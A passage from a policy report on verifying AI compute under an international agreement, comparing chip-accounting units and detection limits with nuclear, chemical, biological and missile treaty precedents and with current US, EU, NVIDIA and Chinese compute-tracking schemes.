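Diverted chips need a building with power and cooling. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors who missed the loss of the chips would find the building, and they recommend tracking the chips themselves from the factory onward.

Scher and Thiergart's main concern is that a violator could divide the work among many small sites. If a training run needs 100,000 H100 chips in one place, inspectors can concentrate on a few very large buildings. But if the chips can work together from a distance, twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could do the same job. Each site would draw only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, so a violator would have plenty of existing buildings to choose from, and a building with 5,000 chips doesn't look very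 distinctive from outside.

Newer hardware makes the sites even smaller. 2,000 of the example operator's chips are equivalent to 5,000 H100s, fill 28 racks and need about 3.6 megawatts. Removing them from one hall would be a loss of three times that hall's detection limit. In the regional total, the same loss would be just above the detection limit if errors were independent and far below it if they were correlated.

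Scher and Thiergart also point out that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate than data centers are. In 2024, more than 80% of the power used by data centers went to work other than AI, so a rule covering every medium-sized data center would send inspectors to many buildings that contain no AI chips. Some of those buildings run classified government networks, and states would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in. Finally, fewer than 20 factories can make the relevant chips, and watching them is easier than searching the world for hidden data centers.

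Tracking chips doesn't necessarily require every declaration to list them individually. An inspectorate that knew how many chips the factories had made could add up the chips declared at all campuses and look for a shortfall. But a worldwide total has the same weakness as a regional one, on a much larger scale. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips, of which 100,000 is only 0.5%, so a small error in production or scrapping records could hide all twenty sites. Even a correct total wouldn't show which owner was missing chips. To find out, the inspectorate would need to follow serial numbers, or at least shipments, from the factory to a particular buyer.

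Scher and Thiergart write that agreements would probably benefit from monitoring both data center construction and chips, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target. They think monitoring data centers alone might be enough in a less hostile setting, such as a government regulating its own companies. Baker and colleagues treat checking for hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips as a separate task from accounting for the known sites.

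### How well can distant sites train one model?

The concern about small sites depends on whether they can work together as one large site. In a common form of training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through different data. The groups then exchange their proposed corrections to the model, average them and continue. Fast links inside one building make this exchange almost continuous, but links between cities are slower, so the chips may spend much of their time waiting.

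By late 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, companies had trained models across more than one data center. Google said it had used several for Gemini Ultra and that its network was fast enough to keep them synchronized. Public estimates are that the run used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips. It shows that distance isn't a fundamental barrier, but it is a poor model for twenty secret buildings, because the sites belonged to one company with an excellent private network.

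A violator without such a network could have the sites exchange corrections less often. Researchers had tested this approach mainly on small models. Scher and Thiergart expected it to work at large scale too, with some loss of performance, but they based this on what they called a cursory understanding of the literature. They also argued that the method needn't be very efficient, because a state determined to break an agreement could pay the extra if splitting the work among twenty sites made it 30% more expensive.

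The same penalty would help inspectors slightly, because a less efficient run needs more chips or more time. If the example's 10²⁶ operations took 30% more hardware, the violator would need about 16,700 chips instead of 12,900. It could take them all from one of the example operator's halls, where the loss would be obvious, or collect them from many operators in amounts below each one's detection limit. If declarations gave hall totals with 200-chip errors, the violator could get enough by taking 300 chips from each of 56 halls, with less than an even chance of an alarm at each. But there would probably be alarms at about 25 of the 56 halls, compared with about three if nothing were missing. An inspectorate would notice this if it looked at all its results together, but might miss it if it handled each alarm as a local bookkeeping problem.

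## How have arms control treaties set accounting units around trade secrets?

Nuclear inspectors have counted material inside commercial plants since the 1970s, and the plants' owners have always had secrets to protect. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material, including what private firms hold. Their agreements with the IAEA follow a model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. West Germany and Japan, which were then building nuclear industries, had worried that inspectors would pass what they saw to foreign competitors. The model's rules on accounting units partly reflect that worry.

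### The boundaries of nuclear accounts

Before a new plant receives nuclear material, the state sends the IAEA information about the plant's design. The IAEA uses this information to divide the plant into material balance areas, following four criteria in paragraph 46(b) of the model agreement.

The size of an area should depend on how accurately the operator can establish its balance. An area that holds fuel assemblies can be large because inspectors can count them exactly, but measurement errors are a reason to draw smaller areas for liquids.

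The IAEA should use walls, seals and cameras to concentrate its measurements on a few points. It may combine several areas, even at different sites, into one if it can still verify what it needs to. If a state asks, the IAEA may set up a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information.

The rules on size and on combining areas would work in much the same way for chips. Suppose an agreement has to detect the loss of 1,290 chips, enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ operations. One of the example operator's halls has a detection limit of about 660 chips. If an AI developer leases that hall and wants to keep the number of chips confidential, the inspectorate could combine the hall with the one next door. If the halls' errors were independent, the detection limit would be about 930 chips for the pair, which is low enough, but 1,316 for all four halls on the campus,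 which is slightly too high. The limit for the pair would also be 1,316 if the two halls tended to have the same errors, so the operator would have to show that they didn't.

Other paragraphs limit what information the IAEA may ask for and how it may use it. Under paragraph 8, the agency may require only the minimum it needs. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises. The state doesn't have to send a copy as long as the design stays available there.

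Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect industrial secrets. It may not pass what it learns to any other state, organization or person, except its Board of Governors and staff who need the information. Because the Board consists of member states, some information can reach other governments, but only as much as the IAEA's work requires. A state can also object to a particular inspector and have its officials accompany inspectors on visits.

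With these protections in place, states report every inventory change in each area to the IAEA within 30 days after the end of the month. After each physical count, they also send a list of every batch, which is a quantity of material that the operator handles as one unit. The IAEA therefore has much more than a total for each area, but it still draws its conclusions area by area. A compute inspectorate could likewise receive a list of racks and draw its conclusions by hall.

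Physical access is more limited. On routine inspections, inspectors have access only to the records and to agreed points in the plant. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. The agreement also allows some inspections without notice.

### Inside the centrifuge halls

In a special area, inspectors check what goes in and what comes out without needing to see the process in between. This keeps the process confidential, but it is adequate only if nothing can cross the boundary unrecorded and it doesn't matter what the operator does inside. What the operator does inside matters a great deal at plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges.

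Centrifuge enrichment plants spin uranium gas in large numbers of machines, connected by pipes into groups called cascades. A commercial plant enriches uranium to about 5% for power reactors. But its operator could produce highly enriched uranium for weapons by rearranging the pipes or sending the same gas through repeatedly, and could put everything back before the next inspection. The best way to check is to look inside the cascade hall, but the hall also contains the machines' design secrets, which would be valuable to competitors and to any state trying to build centrifuges for a weapons program.

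At first, inspectors stayed out of the halls. In a 1985 handbook, the IAEA considered making this permanent by drawing a special area around the hall under paragraph 46(b). Keeping inspectors out would then have required a "complex, costly and intrusive" system of seals and surveillance around the perimeter.

Disagreements, particularly about access, delayed a standard approach to safeguards for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). The project began in November 1980 and brought together the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and the six countries with centrifuge technology: Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. Government documents that Walker examined show that even close partners quarreled. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment business, but by late 1981 the British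 and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA for the plant at Almelo.

After two and a half years, the project recommended letting inspectors make a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls each year. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* calls this the best solution for commercial plants. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* dates the conclusion to February 4, 1983, and adds that the approach was to apply equally to every country with the technology. Britain and the United States also committed to it, although as nuclear powers they had no general duty to accept inspections. As a result, no country's companies would have to show inspectors more than their competitors did.

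According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors make 4 to 14 visits a year, at times the country can't predict, and typically ask to enter the hall within two hours of notifying the authorities. They look for undeclared equipment and rearranged pipes, measure the enrichment of the gas from outside the pipes, and wipe surfaces to collect any traces of highly enriched uranium. Two hours gives the operator time to cover sensitive equipment, but presumably not to rebuild the pipework.

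Inspectors compare the pipes with reference photographs and don't examine the rotors, bearings or other internal parts of the centrifuges. The photographs stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. Some monitors indicate only whether uranium is highly enriched. In a 2019 guide for plant designers, the IAEA suggests fixed inspection routes from which inspectors can see the necessary pipes but not the secret technology. It accepts curtains or covers only if restricting access doesn't protect the secrets well enough.

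The number of visits depends on how quickly an operator could rearrange the cascades and produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The visits don't take much work. In an example from the IAEA's 1985 handbook, twelve visits take up 12 of the plant's 116 inspector-days a year.

### What the compromise missed

The limits on access make some violations harder to detect. Operators or national authorities generally don't allow cameras in the cascade halls, so inspectors can't watch what happens between visits. Durst and colleagues add that inspectors can seldom take gas samples there, and that some countries don't allow unannounced visits at weekends, on holidays or outside working hours. An operator in one of these countries would know in advance when inspectors couldn't arrive unannounced.

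The project's approach had a larger gap that had less to do with trade secrets. It didn't cover undeclared feed, as *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) explains. An operator could bring in uranium that wasn't in its books, enrich it to an ordinary commercial level and secretly remove the product, and the declared accounts would still balance. Similarly, a data hall's records can be correct for every declared chip while undeclared racks run next door. During the negotiations, West Germany and Japan had disagreed with the United States about whether inspections should look for undeclared material.

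Plants also became too large for their accounts to be accurate enough. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% at an enrichment plant, which is very good, but 0.2% is more uranium at a larger plant. The loss the IAEA wants to detect is 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, whatever the plant's size. Boyer and colleagues calculated the uncertainty for plants of five sizes. The IAEA raises the alarm only when a discrepancy reaches three standard deviations, so a loss of three standard deviations has a 50% chance of detection.

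| Plant capacity (tonnes of separative work a year) | Standard deviation of the yearly balance (kg of uranium-235) | Loss with a 50% chance of an alarm (kg) | Multiple of the 75 kg goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 39 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 78 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 76 | 228 | 3.0 |
| 6,000 | 152 | 456 | 6.1 |
| 9,000 | 220 | 660 | 8.8 |

Plants were much smaller when the project ended. By 2010, the plant at Capenhurst in England had a capacity of 5,000 tonnes, and a French plant under construction was to reach 8,200. Some of the uranium in the balance is more useful to a violator than the rest. In *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6*, Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009) found that the alarm level for a 3,000-tonne plant's enriched product alone was about 1.9 times the goal, which is lower than the figure for the whole plant but still too high.

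The IAEA has tried to close these gaps without examining the centrifuges, by adding random inspections and sensitive tests for traces of highly enriched uranium. It has also tried "mailboxes", in which the operator records the movements of uranium cylinders before it knows when inspectors will arrive. The inspectors then compare the cylinders with the entries, which the operator can no longer adjust to fit the inspection. A trial of this method at the German plant in Gronau was successful. A cryptographic commitment could similarly prevent an operator from adjusting a compute declaration after submitting it.

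Much of this would suit a data center. Inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice, follow a fixed route past the racks and compare what they saw with photographs kept on site, while covers hid the network equipment. But a special area would often be a bad choice, because in a hall leased to one AI developer, the number of chips may itself be the valuable secret. At a centrifuge plant, the valuable secret is how the machines work, and the amount of uranium in the hall reveals little about that. A data center operator would be better off asking for a larger area, such as the pair of halls described above.

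### Exact amounts, ranges and national totals for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a much more varied industry. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons and closely related chemicals with few or no civilian uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Firms report to their governments, which report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague.

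The convention's Verification Annex sets the level of detail. The amounts in the table are for one calendar year.

| Chemicals | Who has to declare | How the amount appears |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | A state's main permitted facility, and certain others making more than 100 g | Exact amount of each chemical, including each shipment |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | Sites with a plant above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Exact total of each chemical for the site |
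| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Sites with a plant making more than 30 tonnes | Range for each chemical at the site: 30–200, 200–1,000, 1,000–10,000, 10,000–100,000 or above 100,000 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Sites making more than 200 tonnes in total | One range for all of them together: under 1,000, 1,000–10,000 or above 10,000 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Sites with a plant making more than 30 tonnes of one of them | Range for each plant: under 200, 200–1,000, 1,000–10,000 or above 10,000 tonnes |

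The Chemical Weapons Convention distinguishes between a plant, which is a fairly self-contained building or area, and a plant site, which can contain several plants under the same management. These correspond roughly to a data hall and a campus. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a declaration identifies each relevant plant and its main activities but gives the amounts only for the whole site. A compute declaration could similarly list the halls on a campus but give only the total number of chips across them.

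States also declare national totals of production, imports and exports for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, and of processing and consumption for Schedule 2 chemicals. They break down the trade figures by country, so the OPCW can compare one state's declared exports with another's declared imports. A compute inspectorate could do the same with chip exports, but this would help only with international trade.

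The ranges for Schedule 3 chemicals keep a firm's exact output confidential, since that figure could reveal its market share. They can also hide large changes: a phosgene producer could go from 1,500 to 9,000 tonnes a year without leaving its range. The convention can work despite this because inspectors check that a site's activities are consistent with its declaration and, in particular, that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, rather than trying to account for every tonne of phosgene.

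Ranges this wide would be nearly useless for an account of chips. Suppose the example operator declared that each hall held between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. A hall with 18,000 could lose 8,000 and stay in the same range, although 3,170 would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. The ranges for the eight halls would add up to between 80,000 and 800,000, which is too wide to check usefully against a regional total of 144,000. Ranges would make more sense in a public version of the declaration, with exact figures given to the inspectorate.

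Another reason to want exact figures for chips is that they stay in use for years, so inspectors who doubt a declared number can count the same chips again. They usually can't go back and weigh a chemical company's output from last year, because the company has used up or sold most of it.

### How the chemical inspectorate protects what it learns

Negotiators could draw on earlier treaties when they wrote the chemical convention's confidentiality rules. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) compared the draft with IAEA safeguards and with agreements on missiles and conventional forces in Europe. Like the IAEA's rules, the final rules limit requests to the minimum information necessary. They also require a formal system for grading secrets by uniform criteria, under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*.

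The OPCW's confidentiality policy (1997) classifies information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how much damage a leak could do to a state, a company or the Chemical Weapons Convention itself. The state that submits the information may choose the category, and higher categories bring stricter handling, according to the OPCW's declarations handbook (2008). During an inspection, a state may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection's purpose. Inspectors must work as unobtrusively as they can while still doing their job, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

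The OPCW shares more with governments than the IAEA does. Under the chemical convention's annex, other member states routinely receive the annual declarations so that they can judge compliance for themselves. The level of detail therefore has to be acceptable to firms even when a competitor's government is reading. This may help explain why the convention uses ranges for bulk chemicals, while nuclear operators report batch by batch to an inspectorate that keeps the data to itself.

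The annex also frees the OPCW from liability if its staff leak confidential information. If a compute agreement copied this rule and an inspector leaked an AI developer's figures, the developer couldn't recover its losses from the inspectorate. It might not be able to recover them from its cloud provider either, since contracts like the one between CoreWeave and OpenAI allow disclosures that the law requires.

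### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. From 1995, its members negotiated a draft protocol that would have made states declare biodefense programs, laboratories working with the most dangerous organisms, and certain production plants. Inspectors would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and could have investigated suspected violations.

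On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that the draft wouldn't help to detect or deter violations and would endanger national security and confidential business information. The American drug industry's trade association had already opposed routine visits to sites where nobody suspected a violation. A company's secrets might include its strain of microbe and the best conditions for growing it, and a trained visitor could learn something about these from the equipment alone. In December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the group never met again.

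Supporters of the protocol replied that the draft already protected firms. The planned inspectorate could ask only for the information it needed and would have to work in the least intrusive way, as under the chemical convention. Only a handful of passages in these rules were still in dispute. On random visits, the host state would decide how much access to give. Several countries had held trial visits to biological sites and concluded that managers could protect their secrets. Britain and Germany, which also had large drug industries, were willing to accept the risk. American chemical companies were already receiving OPCW inspectors.

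These replies answered the argument about secrets better than the one about detection. A host that controls what visitors see can hide a violation as easily as a trade secret. Each concession to industry therefore strengthened the argument that the visits would achieve little, and if they achieved little, even a small risk to a company's secrets was hard to justify. It is unclear how much the business argument mattered on its own, because the American government was also worried about its biodefense work and doubted that any such protocol could succeed.

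The detection argument would be weaker for compute. Someone with a vial of bacteria can grow a large quantity in days, so measuring the amount in a laboratory's freezer would mean very little, and the negotiators relied on lists of sites and activities instead. Chips don't multiply, so if 1,000 are missing from a hall, the owner can't grow replacements before the next inspection, and someone may have them elsewhere. The objection about business secrets would remain, and the largest known owners of AI chips are in the country that rejected the protocol.

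### Missile data for the other side, totals for the public

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. While it was fully in operation, each side gave the other a detailed database every six months and reported changes in between. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number, so the other side could track its movements.

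The regular joint figures gave the public much less detail, with only three totals for each country: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads counted on them, and launchers. In September 2022, the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,420 warheads and 800 launchers, while Russia had 540, 1,549 and 759. The United States also chose to publish more detail about its own forces. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the exchange of detailed data soon stopped.

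Under the treaty, the parties disclosed some information only during inspections. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover its warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Under a similar arrangement, the example operator might publish only its regional total of 144,000 chips and give the inspectorate the totals for its eight halls. It would show its rack lists only for the hall that inspectors chose, and only on the day of the visit. The inspectorate would then have no complete set of rack lists for rivals to steal.

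The missiles counted under New START belonged to the two governments that exchanged the data, so each received the other's figures in return for its own. Most AI chips belong to companies. If an American cloud company's chip totals for each data hall went to an inspectorate with Chinese officials on its staff, the US government would gain information about Chinese data centers, but any leak would harm the company and its customers.

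## At what level do current rules and tools count AI compute?

Governments and companies already count AI compute, but for purposes, such as enforcing export controls, that are narrower than a treaty's. Each scheme therefore counts in a different unit.

| Scheme | What it counts | Threshold | Who receives the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access | Computing power supplied to Chinese and certain other foreign companies, at one data center or several linked ones | 12,000,000 units of total processing performance | US Commerce Department | In force since November 19, 2026 |
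| US reporting proposal of 2024 | A networked cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | US Commerce Department | Never took effect |
| EU model documentation form | The training of one AI model | General-purpose models | EU and national authorities on request; in part, firms that build on the model | In use since 2025 |
| NVIDIA's location check | A chip | Cloud operators outside the US | NVIDIA | Reported in December 2026 |
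| Chinese capacity statistics | Standard racks and operations per second | – | Industry ministry, which publishes national totals | In use |

### The American rule on remote access

For years, US export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their remote use. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS concluded that export rules didn't apply to renting out computing capacity, and repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

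The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closes much of this gap with its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A subsidiary elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS decides on applications case by case.

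The rule also applies when a data center starts serving such a customer after its chips have arrived. The owner, the operator or another party to the transfer then needs a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show their users, are exempt. BIS therefore needs to know what a customer does with its chips as well as how many it has.

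The rule doesn't create a general register. BIS learns about a data center mainly when someone applies for a license, and US law generally keeps the contents of applications confidential. BIS also receives some reports on exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Exports of advanced chips to these countries now need a license, but companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An operator with no covered customers might never have to give BIS a total for its halls, campuses or region.

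### How many chips is 12 million?

The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which export controls already used for single chips. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Most AI chips perform about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so their TPP is about the same for both. If the results differ, the chip's TPP is the highest of them. The think tank IFP notes that NVIDIA's H100 exceeds the TPP threshold for a single chip almost tenfold.

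SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* puts the speed of the Blackwell chip, as installed in 72-chip racks, at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 153% more than the H100's. The H100's speed is therefore about 988 trillion operations per second.

- H100: 988 × 16 = about 15,800 TPP, so 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 chips.
- Blackwell: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 TPP, so 12,000,000 TPP is 300 chips, or just over four racks.

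The example operator could rent four full racks to a Chinese company without crossing the threshold, but a fifth would exceed it. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on their type. NVIDIA's later B300, also a Blackwell chip, is much faster at 4-bit arithmetic but not at 16-bit, which gives it about 60,000 TPP, so 200 of them are enough to reach the threshold.

Five racks are a tiny part of the operator's 2,000. With the recording errors assumed earlier, a hall account reliably detects only losses of about 660 chips or more, so 300 chips could go missing from a hall without raising an alarm. To comply with the rule, the operator would need records of which customer uses which chips, and these are among the records that cloud contracts protect most carefully.

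The threshold is low compared with the compute needed for frontier training. At 40% utilization, 300 Blackwell chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is more than the draft treaty would allow in a training run, but the same chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

TPP measures speed, not the total work done. A customer with 299 Blackwell chips for a year stays below the threshold, while one with 3,000 chips for a week is far above it, even though the first can do about five times as much computing.

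### When are two data centers one?

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", because otherwise a provider could easily avoid the threshold by renting a customer 200 chips at each of ten sites. A digital link is enough if, as Morrison Foerster explains, the network lets the data centers pool their resources, spread work between them and copy data from one to another "as a unified whole".

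Separate sites increasingly work as one. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centers across regions. DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*, a case study by a network supplier, describes how the cloud company WhiteFiber joined two data centers 83 km apart into one logical cluster. Epoch AI's rule of thumb would count these as two campuses because they are more than 10 km apart. But the rule starts to apply at 300 chips, which nobody has to split between sites for lack of power, so at that size the clause probably matters more for preventing evasion.

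It isn't clear how broadly the clause applies. Cloud companies routinely copy data between sites and move work from busy sites to quieter ones. On a broad reading, these practices would link the example operator's two campuses, and a larger provider's regions around the world might count as one unit. On a narrow reading, "as a unified whole" would cover only sites whose chips can work together on the same task. If a Chinese customer rented 200 chips on each of the operator's campuses, it would have 16 million TPP on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, it might have two separate amounts of 8 million TPP, neither of which would need a license.

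The law firms' summaries also differ on whose use counts. Wiley describe computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster write of "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rented 200 chips in the same hall, the operator would exceed the threshold only if it had to count their chips together.

Accounting units of this kind can also change without any construction, because an operator could link two data centers by changing their software. The operator would then have to recognize that its unit had grown, and that customers who had been below the threshold might now be above it. A nuclear plant's material balance areas, by contrast, stay the same until the IAEA redraws them.

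Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. That would make compliance easier to show, but the total for a hall reserved for Chinese companies would also reveal how much computing power those companies were renting. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues.

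### The reports that never started

Two years earlier, BIS had proposed something closer to a compute declaration. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on large computing clusters and on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a cluster would have counted if it could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second and its network ran at 300 gigabits per second or faster.

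This threshold is about 130 times as high as the new one. The next table converts these two thresholds and the draft treaty's, using 16-bit speeds.

| Threshold | H100s | Blackwell chips | The example operator's racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 6 | Less than a tenth of one |
| US rule of 2026: 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 300 | 4.2 |
| US proposal of 2024: 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | 40,000 | 556 |

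The example operator's duty to report would have depended on how its chips were networked. A campus of 72,000 chips can perform 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so a fast network across the campus would have made it a reportable cluster. But if the fast network had connected only the chips within each hall, the operator would have had eight clusters of 4.5 × 10¹⁹, all below the threshold, and could have left all 144,000 chips out of its reports.

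One of the two American schemes sets a fixed network speed, which an inspector can measure but an operator can design around. The other uses the words "as a unified whole", which are harder to design around but also harder to apply. The unit being counted has also grown with the technology. The 2023 executive order behind the proposal, signed by President Biden, had set a temporary definition that covered only machines in a single data center.

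The reports would have covered current activities and plans for the next six months. For a firm that is still building, plans are probably more sensitive than a list of installed chips, since competitors could use the plans to predict when it would have capacity to sell. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* says that companies would also have had to answer follow-up questions from BIS. Companies with no relevant activities would sometimes have had to confirm this each quarter, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

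Only the government would have seen the reports. The Defense Production Act, one of the proposal's legal bases, restricts the publication of confidential information that the government collects under it. BIS also asked for comments on how to collect and store the data. Some critics, including Omaar (2024) in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned the use of computing thresholds at all.

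President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and the proposal never took effect, so its confidentiality rules were never applied to a real report.

### One model at three levels of precision

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how they trained them. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. The code includes a model documentation form, which gives some readers more precise information than others about the same model. These readers include downstream firms, which build the model into their own products.

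| Information | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Training time | Number of days, and chip-days for each type of chip | Range, such as 1–3 months | Not included |
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | At least two significant figures | Range | Range |

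Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on 12,900 of the example operator's chips for 90 days. That is about 1.2 million chip-days, which the form lets the developer round to one significant figure (1 million). The AI Office can divide this by the number of days and, allowing for the rounding, estimate that the run used between about 10,000 and 18,000 chips. A national authority would know only that the run took roughly 10²⁶ operations and one to three months. Even if it guessed the type of chip and its utilization correctly, it could only narrow the number of chips to between about 4,000 and 120,000.

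Neither authority would learn which halls the developer had used, who owned them or what else was in them. The form covers a model, whereas a separate European scheme collects energy data on individual data centers. The form also relies on the developer's own figures, which the authorities receive only if they ask. A developer could leave out a forbidden model it had trained, and the form gives no total for the developer's hardware that the authorities could use to detect the missing chip-days.

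A compute declaration could still give some readers more precise figures than others in the same way. Developers have already accepted this arrangement for training compute, although they have less to fear from giving precise figures to a European regulator than to an inspectorate that includes officials from a rival state.

### Finding a chip to within 30 km

NVIDIA is well placed to track chips because it makes most of the ones that other companies buy. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that customers could choose to install. A year later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* that NVIDIA was requiring cloud operators outside the United States to use the service to verify the location of their chips, and would send inspectors to their sites. The aim is to stop chips from reaching restricted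 countries.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares several ways to check a chip's location and favors "ping-based" checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 0.3 milliseconds means a round trip of at most 60 km, which puts the chip within 30 km (about 19 miles) of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Equipment and indirect cable routes also add delays, so a chip that hasn't been diverted may seem farther away than it is, and the inspectorate has to allow for this.

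A check with a radius of 30 km works on individual chips, but it can't show which campus a chip is on, let alone which hall or rack. Two campuses in the same city would probably both fall inside the circle, though WhiteFiber's two data centers, which are 83 km apart, could not. The check would miss ten racks moved to a warehouse across town if the chips stayed connected and kept replying, but it would detect a move to another continent.

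Places in different countries are sometimes less than 30 km apart. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centers, so a single circle could easily include both. Using more servers in different places could narrow the location somewhat.

Ping-based checks are better than simple counts at finding some substitutions, because a dummy can't reply in place of a real chip unless someone has copied the chip's cryptographic identity. But a chip that is broken or disconnected for repair can't reply either, so a missing reply alone doesn't prove diversion. Pings also don't reach unregistered chips or show what work a chip is doing.

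CSET conclude that such a system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. But they also think the system's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. They recommend that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even when it changes hands. To avoid conflicts of interest, they want a third party certified by BIS to run the servers.

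Whoever holds the list would know the owner and intended location of every chip, which amounts to a declaration at the finest level of detail. NVIDIA already knows much of this from its sales, so its own system may reveal less to it than the same system would reveal to a government. But a supplier that tracks its customers' chips could learn how they redistribute hardware after buying it. NVIDIA's checks also don't cover the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The ping reveals little about customers because it is too imprecise to show which hall a chip is in, so an inspectorate would still have to send people to check hall totals.

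### Chinese racks and American racks

China's industry ministry publishes national totals of computing capacity in standard racks and exaflops. A standard rack represents 2.5 kW of power. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, and for AI the ministry usually counts operations on 16-bit numbers. At the end of June 2025, it counted 10.85 million standard racks in use in data centers of all kinds, and 788 exaflops of AI computing.

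A standard rack is a unit of capacity, not a cabinet that an inspector could count. Each of the example operator's racks draws 130 kW and would count as 52 standard racks, so the region has 2,000 racks in the American sense and 104,000 in the Chinese sense. A total in standard racks is also a poor measure of AI compute, because it includes ordinary servers and doesn't show which chips are in use. The region would have 360 exaflops, nearly half of China's total for mid-2025.

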